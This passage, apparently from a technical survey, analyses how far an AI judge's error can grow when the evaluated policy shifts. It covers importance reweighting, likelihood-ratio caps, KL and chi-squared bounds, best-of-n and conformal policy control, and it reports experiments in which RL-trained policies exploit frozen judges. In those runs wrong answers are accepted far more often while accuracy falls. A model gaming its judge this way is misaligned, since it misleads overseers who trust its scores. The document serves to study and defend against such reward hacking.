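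At small distances, reweighting is far cheaper than guarding against the worst case. Calibrating for every policy within 0.5 nats took about 3,800 labels before any finite threshold was possible, while reweighting for one known policy at that distance takes about 15. (Many more are necessary for a stable threshold, as with ordinary calibration.)

The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is a common measure of how much information is lost by weighting. For the 900 labels in the toy example it is 623, so the weighted set is roughly as informative as 623 labelled outputs of the new policy. In a large sample, the effective share of the labels is 1/(1 + χ²), where the chi-squared divergence χ² is the variance of the likelihood ratio under the reference policy. This share is at most exp(−KL) and can be far smaller.

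Suppose again that the policy comes to choose one of two synonyms 70% of the time, now at 100 places in a response. The KL is 8.2 nats, so the developer would need about 3,700 samples by the rule of Chatterjee and Diaconis, or 2.8 million based on the variance. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a similar example and conclude that the variance is a poor guide to the sample size. Both figures are large for a change of wording that may not affect the judge.

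The measured effective sample size can also be too high. If the reference policy writes a certain kind of response once in 2,000 attempts, 78% of calibration sets with 500 labels will contain none. When the two policies otherwise agree, all the weights in such a set are equal, and the formula gives 500 even if the new policy writes that kind of response twenty times as often.

### A guarantee for one calibration set

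The guarantee from Tibshirani and colleagues holds on average over calibration sets. In Pournaderi's simulations of a smooth shift, the plain weighted threshold fell short of its target coverage on about half of the calibration sets. Calibrating for a miss rate slightly below α corrects this, and the theory gives the reduction needed to reach the target with probability 1 − δ.

The allowance depends mainly on the chi-squared divergence and on the average likelihood ratio over the share α of the new policy's responses where the ratio is largest. This average matters because the intervals miss a share α of responses at the target coverage, and in the worst case the missed responses are those with the largest ratios, which have the fewest examples in the calibration set. The single largest ratio appears only in minor terms.

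Pournaderi's main example has a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the calibration population and about 1% of the test population. For policies, the subgroup would be a kind of response that training makes about 21 times as common. The chi-squared divergence is 0.2, and the tail average for α = 5% is 5.2. With 5,000 labels and 95% confidence, the formula gives an allowance of about 1.7 percentage points, so the developer would calibrate for a 3.3% miss rate to guarantee 5%. If every ratio were either 0 or 21, the allowance would be 3.6 points. With 500 labels, even Pournaderi's example requires an allowance of 5.9 points. That exceeds the 5% target, so the method can guarantee 5% only by reporting every possible rating.

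Pournaderi also proves that part of this price is unavoidable. For any shift and any rule that sets a single threshold, there is a distribution of scores for which coverage differs from the target by at least

√((1 + χ²)α(1 − α)/n)/(4√2)

with probability at least one quarter. In the main example with 5,000 labels, this is 0.06 percentage points, so the result shows how the cost grows with chi-squared divergence but says little about its size.

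Chatterjee and Diaconis's warning against relying on the variance does not contradict this. The lower bound applies only when n is at least B²/(4α(1 + χ²)), where B is the largest ratio. For α of at most one quarter, this threshold is at least exp(KL). Reweighting starts to work at about exp(KL) samples, and from then on the chi-squared divergence limits its precision.

Park and colleagues proposed rejection sampling, which keeps each calibration example with probability w/B, where w is its weight, so that the kept examples need no weights. In the toy example B is 3, so the developer keeps every C, about 27% of the As and 25% of the Bs. That leaves about 120 As, 90 Bs and 90 Cs, which matches the new policy's proportions. This is useful for judges that abstain, because the binomial test of Jung and colleagues counts errors and would not be valid for weighted counts, but it works unchanged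 on the kept examples.

However, only one example in B survives, 300 of 900 here, compared with an effective sample size of 623. The result also depends on chance, so two people with the same labels get different thresholds. Pournaderi compared how much wider the intervals must be than plain weighted ones to guarantee 95% coverage with 95% confidence. The extra widths for the main example were as follows.

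| Method | 2,000 labels | 5,000 labels | 20,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted threshold with allowance | 19% | 10% | 5% |
| Rejection sampling | 37% | 18% | 8% |
| No weights, allowance for TV | 12% | 9% | 7% |

The last row shows the method from the section on total variation, which calibrates for a miss rate of α − TV and ignores the ratios. It did best with few labels because TV is only about 0.01 in this example. Where TV was 0.38, it gave no guarantee, while the weighted threshold still worked. Rejection sampling did better than the weighted threshold when the largest ratios were common. For an exponential shift with a largest ratio of 4.1 and 2,000 labels, it added about 10% to the width, compared with 13% for the weighted threshold. Capping the weights and allowing for the resulting bias also helped rejection sampling considerably at small sample sizes.

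These were regression problems with few variables. For a policy trained for a long time on human preferences, the largest likelihood ratio may be in the millions, and rejection sampling would then keep almost no samples.

### Reweighting language-model outputs in practice

The largest test on language models gave discouraging results. Landesberg and Narayan took 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and used logged responses from Llama 3.3 70B to estimate the quality of four other configurations: the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a changed system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a deliberately unhelpful model. GPT-4.1 nano was the cheap judge, and GPT-5 provided labels in place of experts.

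For the three configurations that really differed from the logged model, the effective sample size was 0.4% to 0.7% of the data. Landesberg and Narayan smoothed the weights by making them rise or fall steadily with the judge's score, which raised the effective sample size to 82% to 95%. However, the weighted estimates ordered pairs of configurations correctly only 47% of the time, no better than guessing.

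They attribute this to poor overlap between the policies. For each new policy, they defined a region of typical responses containing 90% of its output. Only 19–49% of the logged responses fell inside that region for the three changed configurations, and smoothing the weights cannot add the missing responses. By their own formula, though, a share of 19% only about doubles the standard error, but they report a factor of 24 for that configuration. Most of the increase must come from uneven ratios within the region.

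The smoothing probably did much of the harm. The unhelpful model's effective sample size of 85% means that its weights have a standard deviation of only about 0.43 around an average of 1. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, weights this even can move an average of 0.75 by at most about 0.19. The unhelpful model's true quality was about 0.27 below that of the others, so no estimate with those weights could have been right. The high effective sample size was a sign that smoothing had removed most of the correction.

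Inaccurate probabilities also contributed. The copy with a different random seed should have had weights of exactly 1 and an effective sample size of 100%, but its effective sample size was 26%. Landesberg and Narayan blame tokenization differences and irregularities in the hosted service, and say they cannot separate this problem from poor overlap. A developer who runs both models on the same software should get more accurate ratios, but this will not improve the overlap.

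It worked much better to generate new responses and score them with the cheap judge, after adjusting its scores to match expert labels on a small sample. This method ordered 94% of pairs correctly. The adjustment assumes that the judge's average error stays the same under the new policy. Training may change that error, so Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking this assumption with 50 to 200 fresh labels for each policy. The unhelpful model failed the check, with the adjusted judge overrating its quality by 0.31.

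*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses likelihood ratios to retrain the judge instead of recalibrating it. The method pauses RLHF, weights each labelled pair of old responses by the product of the two responses' likelihood ratios, retrains the reward model with those weights, and resumes RLHF. The human preference cancels from the ratio, as in the factorization above, so the method needs no new labels. On a summarization task with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the share of summaries that beat a reference summary rose from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6% after two retrainings. A larger reward model, used in place of human raters, decided the winners.

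Those gains are weak evidence for exact weighting. To reduce variance, Ackermann and colleagues raised the ratios to the power 0.001 in their main language-model experiments, which turns a ratio of a million into a weight of 1.014. They also moved the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy at each retraining. In a separate comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 68.6% after one retraining and 71.7% after two. Each figure comes from a single run. Their error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, which helps explain why they chose such a small exponent.

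### Weighting only what affects the judge

Full-text ratios reflect every difference between the policies, including those that don't affect the judge. The policy that opens every answer with "Great question!" gives every calibration response a weight of zero. *Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, calls this kind of problem information overload. Its method, RoWCI, summarizes each input as a structured state intended to explain the judge's errors, and computes the weights from the distribution of states. When the judged model, its policy or the topic changed, RoWCI's coverage was closer to the target than that of other calibration methods.

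Suppose the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is short or long, and the share of long answers rises from 20% under the reference policy to 40% under the new one. Long answers then get a weight of 2 and short ones 0.75, however else the wording has changed. The effective sample size is 80% of the number of labels, even if the KL between the full responses is 20 nats. The developer has to estimate the weights, but with only a few categories this just means counting how many unlabelled outputs from each policy fall in each category.

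*Range-GRPO* (2026) applies RoWCI during training. It turns a judge's scores for unlabelled responses into intervals and corrects the intervals for changes in the policy, which would otherwise break exchangeability.

Using the smaller state space instead of full-text weights requires assuming that, within each state, the judge is wrong equally often under both policies. A policy breaks this assumption if it learns to write long answers that fool the judge more often than the reference policy's long answers do, and developers can't detect this from the weights. Training on the judge's scores directly rewards such answers, so the method is safer for changes of topic or style than for policies trained this way. Developers can test the assumption by labelling some new responses from each state and comparing the judge's error rates between policies.

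## Limiting every likelihood ratio instead of the average KL

When training may reward the judge's errors, the developer needs a bound that holds whichever responses the judge gets wrong. The coin bound does this, but it allows rare responses to become much more common. If a judge errs on one reference response in 10,000, a policy with a KL of only 0.036 nats from the reference can make those errors 100 times as common. The KL stays low because 99% of the new policy's responses have a likelihood ratio close to 1. The developer can rule out such policies by limiting every ratio or by using a measure that is more sensitive to large ratios.

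### The ratio cap and the chi-squared bound

Suppose no response is more than B times as likely under the new policy as under the reference. Each response on which the judge errs then becomes at most B times as common, so

judge error ≤ Bα.

With a ratio cap of 2, an error of 1% can rise to at most 2%, and an error of 0.01% to at most 0.02%. A cap of B also limits KL to at most ln B, TV to at most 1 − 1/B and the chi-squared divergence to at most B − 1, but none of these three limits implies a cap on the ratio.

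For a judge that abstains, the cap limits accepted errors, so selective error is at most Bα × a/a′, where a and a′ are the acceptance rates before and after the change. With the ChatArena figures and B = 2, selective error can rise from 15% to 30% if acceptance stays at 63%. In the worst case, acceptance falls to 26% and selective error reaches 72%.

The rise in judge error equals the covariance, under the reference policy, between the likelihood ratio and an indicator that is 1 when the judge errs and 0 otherwise. A covariance never exceeds the product of the two standard deviations, and the variance of the ratio is the chi-squared divergence χ², which gives

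rise in judge error ≤ √(χ² × α(1 − α)).

In the example with one error in 10,000, χ² is 0.98 even though the KL is only 0.036 nats. The bound gives an error of 1.0%, which is exactly right.

### All the bounds on one policy

Best-of-n sampling is a useful test case because each of these distances has a formula. The reference policy generates n responses, and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. In this example, n = 4 and no two responses have the same score.

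Let u be the share of reference responses that score below a given response. The best of four falls below u only if all four do, which has probability u⁴. The likelihood ratio is the derivative of that probability, 4u³, so it runs from 0 for the worst response to 4 for the best. The distances follow from it:

- The average of ln(4u³) over best-of-4 responses is ln 4 − 3/4, so the KL is 0.636 nats. For general n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n.
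- The ratio is below 1 for u below 0.63. The reference policy writes 63% of its responses there and best-of-4 writes 0.63⁴, or about 16%, so TV is 0.47.
- The average of the squared ratio under the reference policy is 16/7, so χ² is 16/7 − 1, or about 1.29.

The true worst case is a judge that errs on exactly the highest-scoring responses. If those make up 2% of reference responses, the probability that at least one of the four draws is among them is 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%. The table compares this figure with the bounds and also covers a judge that errs on 30% of reference responses.

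| Limit on judge error under best-of-4 | 2% error before | 30% error before |
|---|---|---|
| Pinsker | 58% | 86% |
| Exact TV | 49% | 77% |
| Coin bound | 32% | 84% |
| Chi-squared | 18% | 82% |
| Ratio cap | 8.0% | no limit |
| True worst case | 7.8% | 76% |

For the good judge, the coin bound allows errors to become 16 times as common, although best-of-4 can make no response more than four times as common. For the poor judge, however, this cap of four on the likelihood ratio is useless because 4 × 30% exceeds 100%, while the TV bound comes within about a percentage point of the true value.

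*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that the KL formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. If a model has two equally likely responses, the KL of best-of-n never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is, while the formula grows without limit. The formula overstates the KL by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. For long answers δ is usually tiny, so the formula is nearly exact. Mroueh's 2024 paper also derives the TV and chi-squared formulas as upper bounds, under weaker assumptions about the reward. The ratio cap needs no assumption about ties, because the chosen response is always one of the n draws.

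The exact optimum of KL-regularized RLHF also has a capped likelihood ratio if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The ratio is exp(r/β)/Z, and Z is at least 1, so it never exceeds exp(1/β). Keeping this cap at 4 or lower requires β of at least 0.72.

### More samples under the same cap

With best-of-n, a larger n improves the score but loosens the cap on the likelihood ratio. At n = 1,000, judge errors that were 2% of reference responses could make up nearly all of the output. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proposes a variant whose cap doesn't depend on the number of samples. It draws N responses, keeps the best 1/M of them and returns one of those at random. With N = 1,000 and M = 4, it picks from the best 250. No response becomes more than four times as likely, so the 2% error rate rises to at most 8%.

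This variant also achieves a higher win rate under the same cap. A response from the top quarter beats a random reference response 87.5% of the time by the reward model's ranking, compared with 80% for best-of-4. The variant's KL is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, more than twice that of best-of-4. The coin bound would therefore allow an error of 53%, although the true worst case rises only from 7.8% for best-of-4 to 8%.

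Sriraman and Block measure a reward model by how often it ranks two responses from the reference policy differently from the true reward. When one response comes from best-of-N and the other from the reference policy, that error grows by a factor of at most N. If both come from best-of-N, the factor can be as large as N².

Their analysis also uses a softer version of the cap, the E_M-divergence. It is the average amount, under the reference policy, by which the likelihood ratio exceeds M, counting zero where it does not. Splitting each ratio into the part up to M and the excess gives, in one line,

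judge error ≤ Mα + E_M.

At M = 1, the excess is the TV distance, and the formula becomes the basic bound α + TV. If no likelihood ratio exceeds M, the excess is zero and the bound is Mα. Values of M in between can give a tighter bound than either. For best-of-4 with 2% error, M = 3.76 gives 7.5% + 0.2%, which equals the true worst case before rounding. In general, the best choice of M gives the exact worst case for the two policies, because the worst set of errors consists of the responses with the largest ratios.

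The softer version matters because sampling cannot confirm a strict cap. Even if 2,000 responses sampled from the new policy all have ratios below 4, some unseen response may have a ratio of a million. But the developer can be 95% confident that at most about 0.15% of the new policy's responses have ratios above 4, and the excess is never larger than that share. Judge error is then at most 4α + 0.15%. After long training, most responses may have ratios in the thousands, in which case no choice of M gives a useful bound.

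### Chi-squared divergence and reward models

For a judge with graded scores, the chi-squared argument bounds the average error in the score. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, use it to ask how far the objective measured during RLHF can be from the true one. Their bound adds up three sources of error: the finite sample of prompts and responses, the reward model's mistakes on the new policy's responses, and clipping in the KL penalty. The second term is at most

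√(1 + χ²) × √(mean squared error on the reward model's training distribution).

If the typical (root-mean-square) error is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, best-of-4 can raise the average error to at most 0.15. For a judge that errs on 2% of reference responses, the formula gives a bound of 21%, slightly looser than the 18% above, because it does not subtract the averages before multiplying.

Tang and colleagues also split the factor √(1 + χ²) into one factor for a change in prompts and another for the change in policy. The policy factor uses the prompt on which the policy has changed most, so one unusual prompt can make the bound very loose.

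Their third term concerns clipping the logarithm of the likelihood ratio before computing the penalty, a common way to stabilize training. Clipping changes the penalty but does not cap the ratio itself. If the clipping range is −10 to 10, a response that has become a billion times as likely counts as 10 nats instead of 20.7, so the penalty discourages it less. More samples do not remove the resulting error in the objective.

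### Does a chi-squared penalty work better than a KL penalty?

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that RLHF should penalize chi-squared divergence instead of KL. They assume only that the learned reward and the true reward have a correlation r on the reference policy's outputs, which a developer could measure on a calibration set. Measuring each reward in its own standard deviations, they prove that

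gain in true reward ≥ (gain in learned reward − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r.

Suppose the learned rewards for a prompt follow a normal distribution and r is 0.8. Best-of-4 raises the learned reward by 1.03 standard deviations on average, and the square root is 0.68. The true reward must therefore rise by at least 0.44 standard deviations. If r is below about 0.42, the bound doesn't guarantee any improvement.

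In practice, KL and chi-squared penalties treat extreme responses differently. When the new policy produces a response that has become a million times as likely, that response adds 13.8 to the sum used to compute the KL average and about a million to the sum used for chi-squared. A policy trained with a KL penalty may therefore still give an occasional nonsensical answer that has a high learned reward, while a chi-squared penalty strongly discourages such answers.

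Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in RLHF with a small reward model as the training signal and a larger one as the true reward. They ran five random seeds for each method and reported the median true reward at the best penalty weight.

| Training | Median true reward | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no RLHF | 16.37 | 0 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
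| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

Either penalty prevents the collapse. Chi-squared beats KL by 0.13, half the standard deviation of the KL runs, so the experiment is weak evidence about which gives the higher reward. Chi-squared's smaller spread across seeds is more interesting, though five seeds are few. Laidlaw and colleagues also chose the best penalty weight using the true reward, which a developer normally cannot do.

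Theory does not consistently favour chi-squared either. Sriraman and Block compared their top-share rule with a version of best-of-n that uses a chi-squared penalty, each at its best setting. They constructed cases where the gap between a good policy's win rate and the chi-squared version's can be arbitrarily many times larger than the same gap for the top-share rule. The better penalty depends on whether the developer cares about average reward or about how often one answer beats another.

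A more basic difficulty is that a good policy may also be far from the reference. Suppose the reference policy gets a reward of 10, a better policy gets 14 at a distance of 2, and a policy that exploits the reward gets 30 at a distance of 3. After the penalty, the better policy scores higher than the reference only if the penalty weight is below 2, and higher than the exploiting policy only if the weight is above 16, so no weight ranks it first.

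*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) compares three policies in four small grid-based games: a safe reference policy, a policy trained on the true reward and a policy that exploited the observed reward. For each of ten random seeds, it checks whether any weight on a KL or chi-squared penalty would rank the policy trained on the true reward first. When the policies chose actions by a softmax over estimated values, no seed had such a weight in three of the games, and every seed had one in the fourth. When the policies took the action with the highest estimated value but acted at random 5% of the time, the share of seeds with such a weight ranged from 0% to 60%, depending on the game and the penalty.

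The test compared three finished policies and did not train new ones with the penalty. It also did not involve language models, so it cannot show how often RLHF has this problem. It does show that even careful tuning can fail to find a good weight. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes more generally that KL control limits the damage from a faulty reward but does not repair the reward. The same is true of a ratio cap, which limits both good and bad changes.

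### Choosing the cap from calibration data

A fixed cap on likelihood ratios guards against errors on any response, even if the new policy is moving away from the judge's errors. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026, presented at ICML) uses labelled outputs from a safe reference policy to find out how much of the policy change is acceptable. It alters the policy, whereas the earlier calibration methods alter the judge's threshold.

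The first step is to define a range of policies between the old and the new. For a clipping level c, the method lowers any new probability that exceeds c times the response's reference probability to that limit, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. In the toy example with c = 2, response C falls from 0.3 to 0.2, the total becomes 0.9, and rescaling brings C back up to 0.22. Its likelihood ratio is now 2.2, slightly above the clipping level, so B in the bound Bα must be c divided by the total before rescaling. Very low clipping levels give the reference policy, and very high ones leave the new policy unchanged.

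Next, the method tries clipping levels in increasing order. At each level, it reweights the calibration losses to estimate the clipped policy's risk, adding one imaginary example with the largest possible loss and weight. It stops at the first level where the estimate exceeds the target and keeps the previous level.

In the earlier example, the judge is wrong on only the 90 type C responses among the 900 labelled ones. The target error is now 15%, and each response's weight is the smaller of its likelihood ratio and c. The 810 correct cases have a total weight of 630, and the 90 errors plus the imaginary one have a total weight of 91c. The estimated error, 91c/(630 + 91c), is at most 15% for c up to 1.22. At c = 1.22, the clipped policy writes C 14.9% of the time, compared with 30% for the unclipped policy. If the judge were wrong only on A and the target were 55%, every value of c would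 meet the target and the developer could deploy the new policy without clipping.

Finally, the system generates responses by rejection sampling. It samples a response from the new policy and always keeps it if its likelihood ratio is below c. Otherwise, it keeps the response with probability c divided by the ratio. With c = 1.22, the system keeps every A and B and 41% of the Cs. When c is small, sampling the proposals from the reference policy is more efficient.

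### Why the choice needs its own theory

Reweighting gives a fair estimate for one policy that the developer chose before seeing the labels. A developer who estimates the risk of many policies and picks the most ambitious one that looks safe will tend to pick one whose risk they have underestimated. Suppose 20 policies all have a true error of 12%, the target is 10%, and each policy gets its own 200 labels. A given policy will show an error of 10% or less about 23% of the time, but at least one of the 20 will do so more than 99% of the time. Reusing the same labels for every policy correlates the estimates, which reduces this bias but does not remove it.

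If the developer chooses from a short list of M checkpoints fixed before collecting the evaluation data, Tang and colleagues' bound still applies with an extra ln M inside the sampling term. With 2,000 prompts, one response to each, 95% confidence and no KL penalty, choosing among 20 checkpoints raises the allowance for sampling error from 6.6 to 9.0 percentage points. Worst-case bounds such as Bα don't need this extra term, because they hold for every policy within the cap at once.

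Conformal Policy Control searches a continuous range of policies, so it needs a different argument. The loss on each response is fixed, but c changes how often the policy produces that response. The average loss can therefore rise and fall as c increases, so the standard theorem for conformal risk control again does not apply.

Prinster and colleagues rely on stability instead. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss of the chosen policy is at most

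α + max(α, 1 − α) × ε,

where α is the target and ε is the average relative change in the chosen clipping level when one calibration example replaces another. With a target of 10% and ε = 0.02, the guarantee is 11.8%. Clipping makes this argument possible because a 1% change in c changes the probability of any response by at most about 1%. A small change in the chosen level therefore cannot cause a large change in risk.

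The theorem assumes that the reference policy already meets the target, that both policies can produce the same responses, and that the weights are exact. Prinster and colleagues extend it to several rounds of improvement, but the exact weights then require too much computation. Their implementation instead treats all earlier policies as one mixture and estimates the largest weight from samples, so the theorem does not strictly cover their experiments. The guarantee also holds only on average over prompts and calibration sets, and only if the distribution of prompts stays the same.

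### Results, and what they imply for judges

Prinster and colleagues tested policy control on two main kinds of task. In the first, a learner chose which records to add to its training data on three regression datasets, while trying to avoid ones that broke a constraint. With a target violation rate of 20%, the method controlled violations as prediction error fell. In some cases the controlled learner predicted better than the uncontrolled one, perhaps because it wasted fewer choices.

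The second task was a synthetic version of molecule design. A language model with 14 million parameters generated sequences of 32 tokens, many of them invalid because they broke the problem's rules. Without control, the share of invalid sequences rose above 80% over successive rounds of training. The method held that share near the chosen target, and targets above 60% gave slightly better sequences than no control. A judge would need a much lower target, and the model is tiny by current standards.

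A separate experiment on medical questions used a related method to decide which claims to keep from answers that GPT-3.5-Turbo had already written. The share of false claims among those kept stayed at or below the target, and the method kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives did. This result supports the group's approach to non-monotone losses, but it is not evidence about policy control because the experiment did not change any policy.

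None of these experiments used judge error as the loss, but the theorem allows any bounded loss, so it should apply to judge error too. A developer would label reference responses, record a loss of 1 wherever the judge disagrees with people, and search for the highest clipping level that keeps the estimated disagreement below the target. As with reweighting, human standards would have to stay fixed.

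The method would need many attempts to produce long responses. At a KL of 8 nats, a typical response from the new policy is about 3,000 times as likely as under the reference. With c = 4, the system would keep such a response about once in 750 attempts. The method therefore suits small policy changes or short outputs better than policies trained with a long RLHF run.

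## Judge error measured against KL in training runs

In the worst case for the KL bounds, a policy uses all of its allowed KL to exploit the judge's errors. Training on a judge's scores rewards some of those errors, but it also rewards good answers and changes the policy in many ways that don't affect the judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, recorded judge error and KL in the same training runs, so we can compare the worst case with what happened.

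### False acceptance under a frozen judge

Wang trained two policies, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with known answers. Wang gave the judge the problem and the policy's solution but not the correct answer. The reward was the judge's estimated probability that the solution was correct, and the judge stayed fixed throughout training. Training used GRPO with no KL penalty and ran for 150 to 250 steps of 64 responses each.

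Before training, Wang set a threshold at which the judge accepted 80% of the policy's correct answers. Wang then kept the threshold fixed and tracked false acceptance, the share of wrong answers that scored above it. The table gives six of the twelve combinations of judge and policy. Accuracy was measured on 200 held-out problems, with the policy always choosing its most likely token.

| Judge | Policy | False acceptance before | False acceptance, steps 101–150 | Accuracy before | Accuracy at step 150 |
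|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 45% | 99% | 33% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 26.5% | 86% | 33% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 16% | 47% | 33% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 22% | 54% | 61% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 28% | 76% | 33% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 27% | 89% | 33% | 21% |

False acceptance rose in all twelve combinations. It rose about as much on 324 problems that both policies had always got wrong before training, so easier problems dropping out of the pool of wrong answers cannot explain the increase.

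Under the 3B judge, the share of the 0.5B policy's held-out answers that passed rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%, so a developer watching only the judge's scores would have seen steady progress. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), which found a similar pattern in self-play training, splits the pass rate into accepted correct answers and accepted wrong answers. The pass rate minus accuracy therefore equals false acceptances minus false rejections, each as a share of all answers, and judge error is at least that large. Here the difference grew from 24 to 66 percentage points. Under the 1.5B judge, nearly every answer passed and 9% were correct, so the judge was wrong on about 91% of answers.

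Wang also ran a control in which the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Training with this reward raised the 1.5B policy's accuracy by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges' errors explain the lack of progress for this policy. The 0.5B policy made no detectable gain even with the correct reward. The automatic answer checker marked some correct answers wrong (17 of 300 in an audit), mostly for the 1.5B policy under the 7B judge. Correcting for this lowers the final false acceptance rate for that policy and judge from 54% to about 50%.

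The starting error rate did not predict the final one well. Three judges in the table began with false acceptance between 26.5% and 28% and ended between 76% and 89%. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* found something similar with judges trained to imitate a larger "gold" judge. On a fixed test set, judges that reason before scoring agreed with the gold judge only slightly more than judges that don't. But when policies were trained against the non-reasoning judges, their scores from those judges rose while their scores from the gold judge eventually fell. Policies trained against the reasoning judges scored highly with both their own judge and the gold judge.

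Some judges have an error limit that does not depend on KL. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* considers a judge that works out its own answer without looking at the policy's, then accepts only an exact match. Such a judge can give a wrong verdict only when its own answer is wrong. The 1.5B judge solved 60.5% of Wang's held-out problems, so a judge that solved them that well before comparing answers would have erred on at most 39.5% of the policy's answers, however far the policy moved. This method works only for tasks with a short final answer to compare.

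### How much KL the rise needed

Wang put the onset of exploitation at the point where false acceptance had risen 30% of the way from its starting value to 100%. For the 0.5B policy under the 3B judge, false acceptance rose from 26.5% to that point, about 49%, in about 17 steps, at a KL of 5.0 to 7.3 nats per response. The 1.5B policy under the 7B judge reached that point, about 45%, after about 45 steps, at 13.5 to 15.8 nats, though only two of its four runs have KL measurements on sampled answers.

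The least KL that could produce the first of these rises is far smaller. About 76% of the 0.5B policy's training answers were wrong at the start. The formula for a judge that abstains applies here too, with wrong answers in place of accepted cases:

KL ≥ −ln(0.24 + 0.76 × exp(−kl(0.486‖0.265))) ≈ 0.08 nats.

The runs used 60 to 90 times as much KL. For the 1.5B policy, the minimum is about 0.07 nats, and the runs used more than 200 times that. Even the full rise from 26.5% to 86% could have happened within a KL of 0.53 nats.

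The coin bound could not have predicted where in this range the error would land. Before training, the 3B judge's error was about 25%, including the correct answers it rejected. Starting from that error, the bound reaches 100% at 1.4 nats. At onset, when the KL had passed 5 nats, the judge's actual error was roughly 30–40%.

Answers can be sorted into three groups: correct, wrong but accepted, and wrong and rejected. By onset, the shift of probability between these groups accounts for only about 0.1 nats of the KL. The rest comes from shifts within the groups and from differences between problems that averaging hides.

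Much of that movement was probably sharpening, in which a policy samples its most likely answers more often without learning better ones. By step 50 under the 3B judge, the accuracy of the 0.5B policy's random samples on held-out problems had risen by 13 points, while the accuracy of its most likely answer had barely changed. The same happened with the correct reward, so sharpening is not a sign that the policy is exploiting a judge. But sharpening adds a lot of KL. If the probability of the most likely token rises from 80% to 92% at each of 100 positions, the KL is 5.5 nats, even if the judge's error rate does not change.

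Changes of format also add to the KL. Under a 3B Llama judge, one run of the 1.5B policy almost entirely stopped stating its final answer in the usual way. If a policy follows a convention 95% of the time and then drops it, that alone adds about 3 nats. But it isn't always clear which changes affect the judge's decisions. In one run under the same judge, false acceptance was 95% for wrong answers in the new format and 81% for those in the old format.

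The bound is a theorem, so these runs can't contradict it, but they show that it can be very loose as a forecast. They don't justify discounting the measured KL, though. A developer who divided every measured KL by 60 would be relying on a ratio from an experiment with one task and small models, where it was more than three times as large for another judge and policy. The final error also came close to the worst case under the 1.5B judge, where it reached 91%. The bound may be less loose with a KL penalty, because these runs had no penalty and much of their KL came from changes that earned no reward, which a penalty discourages.

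### Judges that stayed accurate

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, also trained a policy on a frozen judge's scores, and the judge remained reliable. Their judge has 26 billion parameters and comes from a model trained to choose among stated options. It gives a probability that an answer is correct, averaged over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect". Two further parameters, fitted to 1,024 labelled answers, calibrate that probability. Four other language models wrote those answers, so none came from the policy.

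The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, and the task was MATH, a set of competition problems. Training ran for 100 steps of 256 responses with a KL coefficient of 0.001. Accuracy on 500 held-out problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as the 76.9% from training on the answer key. Training on a random reward gave 72.8%.

Throughout training, the judge's average score stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy. Calibration error is more informative, because false acceptances and false rejections can cancel out in an average score. It is calculated by grouping answers by score and averaging the difference between each group's average score and the share of its answers that are correct. Over the whole run, it was 7.4 points. It was 14.1 points for a judge that used the same underlying model but took its probabilities from the ordinary next-token prediction. That judge also undervalued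 the policy's answers, so the special training can't be the only reason the policy failed to exploit the first judge.

In a second experiment, the policy trained for 50 steps only on problems that it usually failed. The judge's average score was now 28%, while true accuracy was 17%. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the gap to the calibration answers, which came from problems of mixed difficulty. No distance between policies would have revealed this change in prompts. False acceptance still held at 9–10% throughout training, but the judge recognized only 65% of correct answers. These figures imply a judge error of about 14%, only slightly below the 17% error of a judge that rejects everything.

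The test by Jung and colleagues on unfamiliar chatbots, by contrast, involved no training against the judge. At a target of 85%, average agreement was 85.2%, and the acceptance rate fell from 63.2% to 55.4%. At a target of 90%, agreement was 90.1% and the judges decided 31.8% of cases. More than 90% of splits reportedly met each target, which is hard to reconcile with averages so close to the targets. Thresholds fitted to 500 examples should vary enough between splits that the average would have to be well above a target for 90% of splits to meet it.

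The three studies differ in several ways at once.

| | Wang | Agnihotri and Kapoor | Jung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Ordinary chat models, 0.6B to 8B | Decision model, 26B | Chain of three chat models that can abstain |
| Task | Grade-school mathematics | Competition mathematics | Open-ended conversation |
| Standard of truth | Answer key | Answer key | Human preferences |
| Source of the shift | Training on the judge's score, no KL penalty | Training on the judge's score, weak KL penalty | Different chatbots |
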